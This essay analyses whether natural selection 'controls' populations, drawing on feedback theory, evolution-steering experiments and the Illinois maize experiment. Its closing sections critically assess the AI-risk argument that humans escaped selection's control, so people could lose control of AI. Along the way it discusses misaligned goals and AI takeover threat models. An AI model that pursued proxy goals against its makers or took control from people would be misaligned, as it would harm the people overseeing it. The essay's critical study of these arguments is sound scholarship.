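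The physicist George Ellis, whom Butterfield quotes, distinguishes adaptive selection from feedback control because selection "does not attain preselected internal goals by a specific set of mechanisms" but favours whatever fits the niche. In Butterfield's toy model of this, individuals die unless they are in the one state the environment favours, and random newcomers replace them. If each newcomer has a 10% chance of being in the favoured state, a population that starts entirely outside it will have about 88% of its members there after 20 rounds. No individual moves towards that state, and a newcomer's chance of being in it stays at 10% however many members are already there. Butterfield says a similar model does not deserve the names "control" or "feedback".

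Real stabilising selection is closer to feedback than this toy model is, because offspring resemble the parents that survived. But in both cases, any feedback control is over the population, not its individual members.

Some critics also point out that selection can make a population less fit. In a hypothetical population, organisms release a substance that benefits everyone nearby, but making it reduces the maker's own reproduction. When all of them make it, each leaves 1.4 offspring. A mutant that doesn't make it still benefits from what the others release, and leaves 1.5. Selection favours the mutants throughout, so they spread until none of the original organisms are left, and the average falls to 1.0 offspring.

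A governor still controls an engine's speed even if the engine burns more and more coal, because a controller of one variable need not improve another. So the example does not affect the claim about shells, but it does refute the idea that selection generally keeps organisms well suited to their conditions, which was the most natural way to read Wallace's comparison.

Stabilising selection therefore has most of the features of a mechanical governor, but it has no separate detector. Someone who thinks control doesn't require a detector can consistently say that selection has feedback control over the average of a trait with a stable optimum. They will then need another reason to exclude the coffee, and the best is probably that people can disconnect selection. Whether or not control requires a detector, the broader claim that selection has feedback control over genes doesn't follow, because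 much of selection is like the contest between A and B, in which there is no deviation to correct.

### Steering evolution without feedback

People can supply a target for evolution. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) reviews attempts to do this with molecules, viruses, microbes and other cells. In these attempts, a control system alters the evolution of a separate system. Only some of the methods use feedback.

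Iram, Dolson and colleagues (2020) adapted a technique from quantum physics called counterdiabatic driving. At any given dose of a drug, a population with frequent mutation will eventually settle into some typical mixture of genotypes. If a doctor raises the dose very slowly, the population stays close to the right mixture for the current dose. If the dose rises quickly, the population lags behind. Counterdiabatic driving adds extra selection to remove the lag. With two genotypes, the approximate rule is

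extra selection per generation = rate of change of ln(x₁/x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the average frequencies that the researcher wants the genotypes to have at each moment. To move the ratio smoothly from 1:1 to 4:1 in 100 generations, for example, the first genotype needs an additional advantage of ln 4/100, or about 1.4% per generation. The researcher removes this extra push once the population arrives, and the ordinary effect of the new dose then keeps it there.

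Iram and colleagues tested the method in simulations of single-celled organisms with 16 genotypes. They took the genotypes' fitnesses from laboratory measurements of how combinations of four resistance alleles respond to pyrimethamine, a malaria drug. One genotype was the most common at low doses and another at high doses. When the dose simply rose to its final level, the population took more than 1,500 generations to catch up. A schedule that temporarily raised the dose to as much as 100 times the final level cut this lag by 1,210 generations. A schedule limited to five times the final level still cut it by 656.

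The target in these simulations was a probability distribution, so reaching it does not guarantee the outcome in any one population. Reaching a target is also easier in a simulation than in a patient. But even when the researchers calculated the schedule from the wrong mutation rates, populations reached the target sooner than they would have without the extra selection, though they strayed from the intended path.

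The exact method requires selection to change with the current genotype frequencies, which is rarely possible in practice. But Iram and colleagues show that if the population is large and mutations are frequent, the required selection hardly depends on those frequencies. A researcher can then calculate the whole selection schedule in advance and follow it without checking the population again. *Treating diseases by steering evolution* (2021), a post on an American Mathematical Society blog, compares this to a waiter who tilts a glass of water while walking, before any water spills, to keep it from spilling.

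This creates a difficulty for Dennett. Following a fixed schedule is more like firing a rifle than guiding a missile, since no information comes back from the population. Yet Dennett's definition of control, which Gentry quotes, requires only that A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. A researcher with an accurate model and suitable drugs could do that with schedules alone, so feedback does not seem necessary for steering something to a chosen state. Feedback makes up for errors in the model and unpredicted disturbances, which in practice often determines whether the steering succeeds.

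### Steering evolution with feedback

An experiment with two species of bacteria shows how large that difference can be. In *Directing microbial co-culture composition using cybernetic control*, Lee, Morlock and colleagues (2025) grew *Pseudomonas putida* and *E. coli* together and tried to keep *P. putida* at 30% of the mixture. These are different species rather than carriers of two alleles, but they compete in the same way, because the one that grows faster takes over. *E. coli* grows faster above about 33.2°C, and *P. putida* grows faster below it. At 33.2°C they grow equally fast, so any mixture should in theory keep its proportions.

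The researchers first relied on this theory and held the temperature at 33.2°C. The mixture stayed near its starting point for a day, but over the week the share of *P. putida* ranged from 5% to 85%. In another run, a computer estimated the mixture every minute from its cloudiness and natural fluorescence, compared the estimate with 30%, and adjusted the temperature. *P. putida* stayed at around 30% for seven days, or about 250 generations. The main inaccuracy was a consistent 10% offset between the computer's estimates and separate measurements of the cells.

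Lee and colleagues also ran a second culture with feedback. The two cultures needed different average temperatures, 33.33°C and 32.35°C, apparently because the bacteria had changed in different ways. No single schedule written in advance could have suited both, but the computer kept both near 30% without any information about the changes.

Gutiérrez Mena, Kumar and Khammash (2022), in *Dynamic cybergenetic control of bacterial co-culture composition via optogenetic feedback*, had already done something similar with two strains of *E. coli* grown in a low dose of an antibiotic. They engineered one strain so that blue light made it produce an enzyme that inactivates the drug. Brighter light therefore made that strain grow faster. It took over under constant bright light, and the other strain took over in the dark. With a computer adjusting the light, the researchers could hold the strains at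 a chosen ratio for over 80 generations and change that ratio during the experiment.

Evolution can also make a controller fail. According to Lee and colleagues, control in the light experiment was excellent for 40 hours, but then mutations let cells escape it, and the mixture drifted despite the computer's continued corrections. A mutant that does not respond to the light and grows quickly has an advantage over its engineered relatives. Lee and colleagues used temperature partly to avoid this problem, but their experiment ended before any such mutants took over, so it is unclear how long their control would have lasted.

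Researchers can use feedback to regulate the strength of selection without aiming for any particular mutation. In *Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance*, a robot ran up to 864 populations of bacteria in parallel and adjusted each one's drug dose every 4.2 hours. The target was to inhibit growth by 50% compared with the ancestor in a drug-free medium. As a population became more resistant, its dose rose, so the pressure to evolve more resistance continued.

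Experiments with full feedback are still fairly new. *Cybergenetic control of microbial community composition*, a review of methods for controlling mixtures of microbes, lists only four known complete systems. One of them, from 2021, kept two strains of *E. coli* at a set ratio for more than 25 hours by adding whichever amino acid the scarcer strain needed. Quanta Magazine's *The New Quest to Control Evolution* reports that, apart from traditional breeding, most successes in deliberately steering evolution have involved microbes or proteins over short periods.

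In the experiments that hold a mixture at a chosen ratio, selection works like a heater and the computer like its thermostat. The computer was programmed with a target of 30% *P. putida* and used the bacteria's different growth rates to reach it. When Lee and colleagues left out the feedback, the bacteria went on competing, but nothing brought *P. putida* back to 30%.

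## Testing whether selection has goals and can choose among outcomes

The computer that held *P. putida* at 30% could have held it at 60% if its programmers had preferred that. For X to have goal-directed control of Y, X must have a goal and be able to bring Y to whichever of several states it aims at. Natural selection might meet only the first requirement. A process that always led to the same end could perhaps count as having a goal, but it couldn't pursue a different one.

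### What goal-directed definitions of control require

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), complained that Dennett never made "can" concrete, and offered a version for connected machines. One machine can put another into a given state by a given time if some sequence of signals from the first would have that effect, even if the first machine will in fact send different signals. We test this by replacing the first machine's signals with others and checking which state the second machine reaches.

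Selection passes this test if the signal is the selection coefficient, s, because different values of s would take a population from any mixture of sequences A and B to any other. But railway points also pass, because they can send a train to either of two towns. McCarthy's "can" leaves out why the first machine sends its signals. Dennett's "wants" has to account for that, so what the controller does must depend on which state it wants the other system to be in. The value of s depends on the environment and on what the sequences do, not on whether anything wants sequence A to win.

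Another way to measure control is to ask how often a controller would succeed. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, describes a poor batter, Frankie, who closes his eyes, swings, and hits the home run he intended. Frankie has little control over this, because he would nearly always have missed if the ball had come slightly faster or higher. Shepherd holds the intention fixed, varies the circumstances and counts the successes. A darts player who hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 varied circumstances has a 0.11 degree of control over hitting it. If 82 of the darts land within five inches of the bullseye, the player's degree of control over getting that close is 0.82.

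In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) accepts that systems can have control without being agents, even though this measure seems to need a mind with intentions. For control, it is enough that we can model a system's behaviour with goal-states and processes that lead the system to satisfy them.

Selection's score then depends on which goal we put in the model. Suppose a population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of A and B, and the environment is equally likely to give either one a 1% advantage. Selection succeeds about half the time if the goal is for A to replace B, and almost every time if the goal is for the favoured sequence to replace the other. But we chose the second goal to match what selection does. The darts player's intention exists before the throw and helps cause it, so an observer can't pick whichever goal gives the player the best score.

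Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they also expect a controller to be able to change its goals. A thermostat fails this test because people set its target. The definition is broad enough that companies and nations can be in control even if nobody has stated their goals, because an observer can infer a goal from behaviour. For example, mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although the field never explicitly set it.

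An observer can infer a goal from what mathematicians do because mathematicians have goals of their own. Chin and colleagues trace the field's goal to the aims of people and institutions, which they negotiated with one another over time. The organisms in a population have no aims about allele frequencies that could form a shared goal, so an observer can't infer one from their births and deaths in the same way.

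Selection may best fit an account of control that doesn't mention wanting. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), analyses cases in which one thing controls others through an intermediary. In "criterial delegation", X controls Y by setting a criterion that Y applies when it controls other things. Examples include setting a thermostat's target, choosing what counts as success for a search program, and giving someone orders. Designing a car is mostly not an example, because the car does not control anything.

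Nothing in this definition requires X to have a mind. Suppose that animals whose nervous systems made them eat more of anything sweet got more energy and left more offspring. Their descendants now use sweetness as a criterion when they choose food. Selection has in a sense given them that criterion, and they apply it thousands of times without further help. (The criterion is sweetness and not the number of offspring, so an animal's aims can differ from the effect that made them common.)

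It is doubtful whether selection set the criterion. A person who sets a thermostat to 20°C could have set it to 18°C in the same house. The sweet tooth spread because sweet foods contained energy, and nothing could have chosen to give the same animals in the same surroundings a taste for bitter foods instead. Benson-Tilsen's definitions can't settle this because they rely on everyday ideas like "determines" and "selects", which Benson-Tilsen admits is unsatisfying.

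### Whether selection aims at fitness

If selection has a goal, fitness is the obvious candidate. The geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, seems to support this. In modern terms, the theorem says that the part of the change in a population's average fitness caused by selection changing allele frequencies equals the genetic variance in fitness. This variance measures how much the organisms' genes make them differ in fitness. Variance can't be negative, so this part of the change can't be negative either. Fisher compared the theorem to the law that entropy increases, and many readers took it to mean that average fitness always rises.

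In a haploid population where all the organisms reproduce at once, the theorem takes the same form as Li's theorem, so the change due to selection is the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. The organisms that release a helpful substance show what this leaves out. Suppose a fraction m of the population makes the substance. Each organism leaves 1 + 0.5m offspring, minus 0.1 if it is a maker. When half the population are makers, makers leave 1.15 offspring and the others leave 1.25, so the average is 1.2 and the variance is 0.0025. The theorem then gives a rise of 0.0025/1.2, or about 0.002.

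But selection also reduces the makers' share from 50% to about 47.9%. Everyone then gets less of the substance, so each organism has about 0.010 fewer offspring, and average fitness falls by about 0.008 overall. The theorem correctly gives the rise of 0.002 but leaves out the loss of 0.010, which counts as a worsening of the environment under the theorem even though selection caused it. George Price explained in 1972 that the theorem is true but concerns only part of the change.

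So the theorem does not show that populations get fitter, let alone that selection is trying to make them fitter. The philosopher Samir Okasha looked for a more general proof that selection maximises fitness. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, he examined Fisher's theorem, the geneticist Sewall Wright's models of populations climbing "adaptive landscapes", and a recent mathematical project by the biologist Alan Grafen. Okasha concluded that no theoretical argument justifies the general claim. Biologists who think selection has made a trait close to the best possible need evidence about that trait.

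Another difficulty is that fitness is not a fixed target, because different environments favour different types. In the test-tube experiments with RNA, the resistant mutant was fitter only when one chemical was present. If the target is defined as whatever type selection is already favouring, reaching it is a poor test of whether selection has a goal.

Someone who thinks selection has a goal can reply that a person may want to win whatever game they are playing. The person's aim stays the same while the means change, and fitness could be selection's fixed aim in the same way. This reply is reasonable, but its defender has to say whose fitness selection aims at. It can't be the population's average fitness, which falls in the example above. It also can't be the fitness of individual organisms, because the *t*-haplotype spreads among mice although it kills or sterilises those that inherit two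 copies.

The remaining claim is that types with higher expected reproductive success tend to become more common. This is true, but it only describes selection again. During a drought, households with deep wells tend to keep their water longest, but we don't conclude that droughts aim to reward deep wells.

### Okasha on organisms and "Mother Nature"

Biologists often describe living things as if they were agents. They might say that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it, although a cactus has no thoughts about animals. Okasha distinguishes between treating the products of selection, such as the cactus, as agents and treating selection itself as one, as people do when they write that "Mother Nature" chose the spines. He thinks the first is often justified and the second often causes confusion.

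Treating an organism as an agent is useful when the organism has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's own fitness. If a cactus's spines, thick skin and roots all evolved because they helped it survive and reproduce, a biologist who finds an unfamiliar structure on the plant can sensibly ask how that structure helps too.

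The approach works less well when parts of an organism have conflicting effects. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, stop the plant from making pollen. This helps those genes reach future generations, but we can't explain it as something the plant does for its own benefit.

Okasha points out that the models in which selection maximises fitness make restrictive assumptions, which real populations do not always satisfy. The contest between A and B satisfies them. A's advantage is constant, so if we imagine Mother Nature picking the better of two sequences, we correctly predict that A will usually win once it is common enough to be unlikely to be lost through drift. Imagining her in the population with the helpful substance would mislead us, because a sensible chooser would prefer everyone to leave 1.4 offspring, but selection leads to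 a population in which everyone leaves 1.0.

Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle as much as Okasha hopes. Humans are agents despite having conflicting desires, so unity seems to be a matter of degree. The same facts about evolution can also be described with different things as the agent. In red fire ants, workers with a particular genotype at a gene called Gp-9 decapitate queens with a different genotype, probably recognising them by smell. We could describe this as an allele eliminating its rival, or as workers killing queens.

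This objection weakens Okasha's rule about when to treat genes as agents, but it doesn't support treating Mother Nature as one. If we can choose which agent to put in the story, the fact that a story with Mother Nature sometimes works is weak evidence that selection has goals.

### Direction by an enclosing structure

The best argument that selection has goals comes from the biologist Daniel McShea, who thinks evolution can have goals without a mind or a plan. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that in everything that seems goal-directed, a small thing moves within a larger structure that directs it. His examples include thermostats, torpedoes, animals looking for food and evolution itself. Such systems return to a path after a disturbance (persistence) and find it from different starting points (plasticity).

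One of the clearest examples is a dung beetle rolling a ball of dung. It keeps a straight course over stones and through grass to get away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal the ball. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, explain that the beetle steers by polarised light in the sky. Beetles wearing small shields that hide the sky can't find their way from the pile. The beetle needs its eyes and brain to steer, but the information about direction comes from the light, which has no wants.

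Evolution can have a similar structure. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean that probably had no predators. Birds there could feed and nest safely on the ground, and flying may have put them at risk of being blown out to sea. Their descendants lost the ability to fly. The flightless birds died out when the sea rose over the atoll. After the land re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled there again and evolved flightlessness a second time. In McShea's terms, the island's ecology directed the lineage of rails much as the light directs the beetle.

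This account explains how something can head towards a state that does not exist yet without the future affecting the past. The ecology that favoured flightless birds was already in place when the first rails landed, before any flightless birds existed there. The account also covers cases that failed the test for feedback. Sequence A's share rises from any starting point above zero, and keeps rising after an accident kills many of its carriers. Its rise is therefore persistent and plastic, even though nothing detects or corrects a deviation.

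On such a broad account, even a rock falling down a well is slightly goal-directed, because gravity directs it. Babcock and McShea accept this because they think goal-directedness comes in degrees.

Which thing is goal-directed matters more for the question of control. On this account, the beetle and the lineage of rails are goal-directed, and the light and the ecology direct them. The light does not have the goal of separating beetles from dung. So even if McShea is right about the rails, selection directs them towards flightlessness but need not have flightlessness as a goal.

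Babcock and McShea draw a related distinction between being goal-directed and being an agent. A swimmer caught in a rip current moves steadily away from the shore, and so does a swimmer who wants to escape some noisy children. Only the second is an agent, because the movement is directed from inside the swimmer. An evolutionary trend like that of the rails is more like the first case, because its direction comes from outside the lineage. The trend is therefore goal-directed but has no agency.

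Babcock and McShea allow that one thing can control another without wanting anything. They use "control" in a sense that Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Aldabra's ecology probably controls the rails in this sense, which is close to difference-making control. But Babcock and McShea's own example of a dice player seems to require more. They deny that the player controls the result, even though the player's throw determines how the dice land. The natural explanation is that the player can't choose which numbers come up, and Aldabra's ecology can't choose an outcome for the rails either.

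### The Illinois maize experiment

People can choose an outcome for a population, and an experiment with maize shows the extent of this ability. In 1896, C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize for kernel composition at the University of Illinois. Dudley (2007) recounts in *From Means to QTL* that all the plants came from one variety, Burr's White. Hopkins set up four lines, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. In each generation, the breeders analysed individual ears and kept about one in five, choosing those with the most or the least oil or protein, depending on the line.

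The original kernels contained 4.70% oil. Smith (1908) reported in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* that the high-oil line had reached 7.37% after ten generations. The low-oil line had fallen to about 2.7%. *Illinois chemical strains* reports 15.36% for the high-oil line and 1.01% for the low-oil line in the 1949 crop, the 50th generation. By the 61st generation, both lines were outside the range found in maize not selected for oil. After 100 generations, the high-oil line contained about 22% oil and was still gaining.

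After 48 generations, when the high-oil line was at about 13.5% oil, the breeders started a new line from it and selected for less oil. They also started a new line from the low-oil line and selected for more. Seven generations later, they took some maize from the first new line and began selecting it for high oil again. Oil content in all three new lines was still moving in the chosen direction when researchers compared their later generations in field trials.

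The breeders ran the reversals to find out whether the lines had run out of genetic variation, but the reversals also demonstrate goal-directed control. Starting from the same maize, the breeders could raise or lower its oil content, and their aim determined which ears they kept, which fits Dennett's definition. They also succeeded repeatedly, as Shepherd's account requires, and set and changed their own goals, as Chin and colleagues require.

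The breeders' control had limits. The low-oil line made no further progress after about the 76th generation, and its oil content could not fall below 0%. Selection for oil also had side effects. Between generations 65 and 100, starch in the high-oil line fell from 43.5% to 33.6% of the kernel. The breeders' goal was a certain kind of kernel, not particular DNA sequences, and they changed allele frequencies as a means to it without knowing which alleles were involved. Dudley gives an estimate that at least 69 genetic factors separated the two oil lines after 90 generations.

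Natural selection can also produce large changes in a consistent direction. All twelve of Lenski's bacterial populations became fitter in their flasks. But selection could not have chosen to make six populations fitter and the other six less fit. Somebody would have had to change the environment to get that result. The Illinois breeders could breed maize from one variety for more oil and for less oil in the same years, without needing the climate to favour oily kernels in one plot and less oily ones in another.

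One objection is that breeders are part of the maize's environment. When they start keeping the ears with the least oil, they change that environment, and the maize responds just as it would if insects had begun eating the oiliest kernels. The objection is right about the maize. In both cases, alleles that reduce oil become more common because their carriers leave more offspring.

The difference is that the breeders changed which ears they kept in order to get maize with less oil, while the insects eat oily kernels because oil is nutritious. The insects would eat them even if this had no effect on later generations of maize. The breeders could also change their methods while keeping the same target, and they did change their breeding procedure several times during the experiment. In the wild, nothing aims to produce a particular kind of maize by changing which plants reproduce.

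### Whether a goal is only a useful description

People who think that selection has goals can reply that this makes goals too mysterious. When we say that a breeder has a goal, we may only be using a convenient description that helps us predict what the breeder will do. If the same kind of description helps us predict what selection will do, then selection has a goal in the only sense that matters. On this view, it is useful to describe any process that tends to optimise something as having a goal.

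Biologists disagree about how far to trust such descriptions. *Agential thinking* reports that Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who treat evolved things as agents of "Darwinian paranoia", while Dennett defended the practice as useful. However, the usual defence does not cover treating selection itself as an agent. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a later paper by Okasha, explains that biologists treat organisms "as if" they were agents without deciding whether they really are. They treat mainly organisms this way, and sometimes genes and groups, but not usually the evolutionary process.

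The reply still has some force, because nobody needs to locate a goal in a breeder's brain to know that the breeder has one. But anyone who accepts the reply for selection should accept it elsewhere. Water from thousands of springs flows down to the same sea, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point and flows on. We can predict this quite well by supposing that the river is trying to reach the sea. If expensive bakeries close and cheap ones expand, bread may become cheaper even though no baker wants it to, so by the same reasoning the market is aiming at cheap bread.

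McShea might accept this conclusion, since a theory that counts falling rocks as goal-directed can count rivers too. The conclusion isn't absurd, but it makes "having a goal" a much weaker condition. Almost anything that reliably ends in the same state would have a goal, and goal-directed control would be hard to distinguish from outcome-fixing control.

A stricter version of the reply would attribute a goal only when doing so predicts something that a simpler description misses. The river does badly by this standard. If its water runs into a deep basin in a dry region, it will stay there and evaporate, even if the sea is just beyond a low ridge. We can predict this from gravity and the shape of the land, but not from a goal of reaching the sea. Likewise, a market that supposedly aims at people's welfare may reward a factory for cutting its costs by dumping waste in a river, much as selection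 favors organisms that stop making the helpful substance. Attributing a goal to the breeders does improve our predictions. If we know they want more oil, we can predict that they will adopt a more accurate oil test when one becomes available, even if they have never used it before.

Selection falls between the river and the breeders. Saying that selection aims at fitness is a good shorthand when one type has a steady advantage, but it is misleading when a type's success makes everyone worse off. Someone could reasonably call fitness a goal in the first case if they would also say similar things about some markets.

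Even then, selection would have a goal without being able to choose among several. If a river had the goal of reaching the sea, it still couldn't choose to climb a mountain instead, although engineers could pump its water up there. Similarly, if selection's goal is for fitter types to spread, it can't choose to preserve the makers of the helpful substance instead, even though the population would do better with them. A breeder could do that by keeping the makers and discarding the rest.

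## Judging the argument that humans escaped selection's control

People who warn about AI often give human evolution as an example of a creation getting away from the process that made it. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection controlled our ancestors.
2. Selection produced minds that pursue things other than leaving as many descendants as possible.
3. Those minds now act against selection, for example by using contraception.
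4. A maker can therefore lose control of a product more capable than itself, and people could lose control of AI in the same way.

Hardly anyone sets the argument out like this. Its parts come from works written over about 17 years, not all of them to make the same point.

### How the argument developed

In November 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. One of Yudkowsky's, *The First World Takeover*, describes how natural selection began, long before humans existed. For billions of years, things existed because they had formed by accident or lasted a long time, and a star that burned longer did not make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule or set of molecules began to copy itself.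 Some copies contained errors, and a few of those errors made the copies better at copying themselves. In this story, selection takes over the world. Humans do not appear as its opponents, and nothing controlled the Earth before it.

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published four days later, brought humans into the argument. It is an imaginary dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have just noticed our ancestors. The Believer expects brains to design complicated machines within centuries, where evolution needed hundreds of thousands of years, and declares that "Genes are on the way out!" The Skeptic replies that these creatures would die within a week without plants to eat. According to a comment below the dialogue, its main purpose was to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed in advance. The comparison was about brains overtaking evolution in the speed of design,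 and it didn't depend on whether evolution had ever been in control.

The AI researcher Nate Soares later added human motives to the argument. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to spread their genes. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from 2023, quotes Soares's conclusion that an AI's early good behaviour will "predictably fail to generalize with the capabilities".

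Yudkowsky and Soares then used the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, compares the people who train AI to natural selection because they keep adjusting a system until it behaves usefully, without knowing what inside it produces the behaviour. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrated the danger with food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos.

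### Misalignment without a loss of control

These works contain two arguments that are easy to confuse. The misalignment argument requires only that selecting for X can produce something that does not pursue X. The takeover argument also requires a controller that had control and lost it. If someone tries to train a dog to sit and it learns to beg instead, the dog is misaligned, but it hasn't taken control from its trainer.

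Good evidence supports the misalignment version, and some of it comes from animals much less capable than humans. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes at the sound of running water but ignored visible leaks that people had made silent. A beaver that wanted to keep its pond full would have fixed those leaks too. The habit of plugging holes spread because it kept ponds full, but the sound of running water triggers it.

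People do not pursue reproduction single-mindedly either. *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to the book, points out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people wanted as many genetic descendants as possible, we would expect donors to pay the banks. Most tyrants also could have had thousands of children but didn't try.

According to the supplements, our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, and selection could more easily produce genes that linked sweetness to an existing reward system than genes that gave an animal the concept of a healthy diet. This explanation requires very little control. Selection must have made a difference to which desires became common, but it need not have had a goal or been able to choose a different result. So the misalignment version of the argument does not depend on any stronger claim about selection's control.

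*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a hostile reply from 2026, accepts that such a mismatch is possible but objects that people go on to claim far more. An AI's aims might differ from what its makers selected for without being unrecognisable, and the human example doesn't establish that they will almost certainly be so. Most people still eat, fall in love, compete for status and raise children, much as their ancestors did.

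A defender of the stronger claim can answer that old desires produce new behaviour when people gain new abilities. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease. When people eventually eradicated smallpox, they acted on curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which were already there. A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* similarly argues that parental love once led fairly directly to more surviving descendants, but that parents in an industrial society have many ways to help the children they already have. Both examples show that growing abilities can widen a mismatch, but not how wide it will get, and one species is a small sample from which to estimate that for AI.

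### Whether selection had control to lose

The takeover version needs one sense of control in which selection controlled our ancestors and no longer controls us. The earlier tests give these results:

| Sense of control | Did selection have it over our ancestors? | Have people ended it? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | Yes, over allele frequencies | No |
| Outcome-fixing | Sometimes, mainly for common alleles with a clear advantage | For some alleles |
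| Feedback | Arguably, over the averages of some traits | They have weakened it for some traits |
| Goal-directed | No | There was none to end |

No single sense of "control" makes both step 1 and step 3 true. If control means making a difference, step 1 is true because selection affected which alleles our ancestors carried, but step 3 is false because selection still affects allele frequencies. If it means steering toward a goal, step 1 is false because selection never had that kind of control. The argument sounds convincing because it is easy to switch from the first sense to the second partway through. Step 3 then seems true because people don't pursue the goal attributed to selection.

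The middle rows of the table are the best places to look for a real loss of control. For example, doctors now save many very small and very large babies, so stabilising selection on birth weight has weakened. If stabilising selection counts as feedback control, people have removed some of it. But farmers did much the same for their animals by feeding and sheltering them. Selection can also still act on other human traits, so this change falls far short of humanity as a whole escaping selection's control.

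Someone could defend the takeover version by changing what "takeover" means. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the fate of the universe came to depend on the first replicator. People have taken over from selection in roughly that sense, since whether a valley contains forest or maize now depends largely on somebody's plans. This change is important, but being displaced as the main cause of something is different from losing control of it. A dam can replace rainfall as the main influence on a river's level without rainfall having lost control of the river. People worried about AI fear that humans could become unable to carry out their plans for the future, which is worse than displacement.

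### Contraception and falling birth rates

Birth rates are the usual evidence for step 3. According to *A lot of people want kids*, the number of births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, from roughly three or four to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions. A commenter on Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) put the world average at 2.3, slightly above the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

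These figures are good evidence that people do not try to have as many children as they can, but not that selection has stopped. Selection depends on differences in how many children people have, not on the total.

Contraception can even strengthen selection. Suppose that half of a population wants children and the other half doesn't much care either way. Without contraception, both types have four surviving children per couple, because sex usually leads to births, so wanting children gives no advantage. With contraception, couples who want children have 2.4 and the others have 1.6. The average has fallen from 4 to 2, but couples who want children now have 50% more than the others. If people always married their own type and children took after their parents, those who wanted children would go from 50% to 60% of the population in one generation.

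Real children don't take after their parents so reliably, and much of the difference in family size comes from religion, education and money. Two commenters on Cannell's essay disagreed about how much this matters. One expected high-fertility groups to replace low-fertility ones, and called natural selection "error correcting". The other replied that culture changes faster than genes and that no community is immune to the influences that have reduced birth rates elsewhere.

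The timescales support the second commenter, at least for the next few centuries. If a heritable taste for large families gave its carriers a 10% advantage and started at 1% of the population, it would take about 48 generations to reach 50%, or around 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. The fall in birth rates since 1950 took about three generations. In that time, the taste would have spread from 1% to only 1.3%. Genetic change this slow can't explain the fall or quickly reverse it.

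"Error correcting" is also too generous. If people who want more children have a steady advantage, their share rises whether the birth rate is 1.5 or 5, so this is no more feedback control than the contest between A and B. Contraception has changed which traits lead to more children. It would end selection on family size only if differences in the number of surviving children were unrelated to anything people inherit.

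### What selection favoured in humans

Some critics think the argument also goes wrong at step 2, because humans have done very well by selection's standards. Cannell measures success by counting copies of genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. These critics think it is a mistake to fault evolution for failing to make people care about their genes when humans are so numerous. They would count it as a failure if a series of intelligent species had stopped reproducing and died out, but no remains of earlier civilisations have been found.

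Opponents replied that selection favours alleles that increase their share of a population, whether or not the population grows. An allele can spread while making everyone worse off, like the one that stops organisms from releasing a helpful substance. Cannell answered that selection also acts at higher levels. A species whose members keep undermining one another may die out, and organisms have evolved defences against selfish genetic elements. His opponents accepted this but thought higher-level selection explained only a small part of evolution. They also accused him of picking an extreme result and then deciding that it had been evolution's goal all along.

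That accusation seems fair, since choosing the target after the throw doesn't test a darts player's skill. But anyone who uses the analogy to argue that the mismatch between human desires and fitness was a disaster for human genes has to explain why there are now so many copies of them. Cannell draws an optimistic lesson for AI from this, but he thinks the comparison doesn't hold if a single AI suddenly takes over the world, because human success came from billions of people whose odd desires partly cancelled out.

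Katja Grace's essay on forsaking natural selection uses a broader standard. She suggests that selection favours things that come to exist, last and sometimes make copies, which include ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains as well as genes. Humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and even of spreading through the galaxies, so by this standard it may be serving selection very well.

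The obvious objection is that this describes durability rather than natural selection, which depends on heritable differences in reproduction. A rock can last a long time, but it has no offspring that resemble it. Selection can also favour a type that is driving its own population to extinction, which would be strange if it favoured existence in general. Another objection is that Grace's standard offers no reassurance even if we accept it. Survival is useful for almost any purpose, so it's no surprise that humans are good at it, and a dangerous AI might be good at it too without doing anything its makers wanted.

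A more basic objection to step 2 is that fitness measures how well a trait is doing and is not a fixed target. Some bacteria benefit from making a toxin in one situation and from not making it in another. Rewarding an animal for opposite behaviours at different times would be an odd way to give it a single aim, whereas a program learning to play Go is always rewarded for winning.

Defenders reply that training a Go program works the same way. A tactic that wins early in training may lose once the opponents improve, but the program is still rewarded for winning. Similarly, selection still favours leaving descendants when making a toxin stops being useful. This is a workable way to describe selection, but the two cases still differ. Training shapes all of a Go program's play towards winning, whereas selection gave humans a collection of desires. One of these, the desire for children, happens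 to be close to fitness, but it competes with the rest.

### Whether evolution resembles AI training

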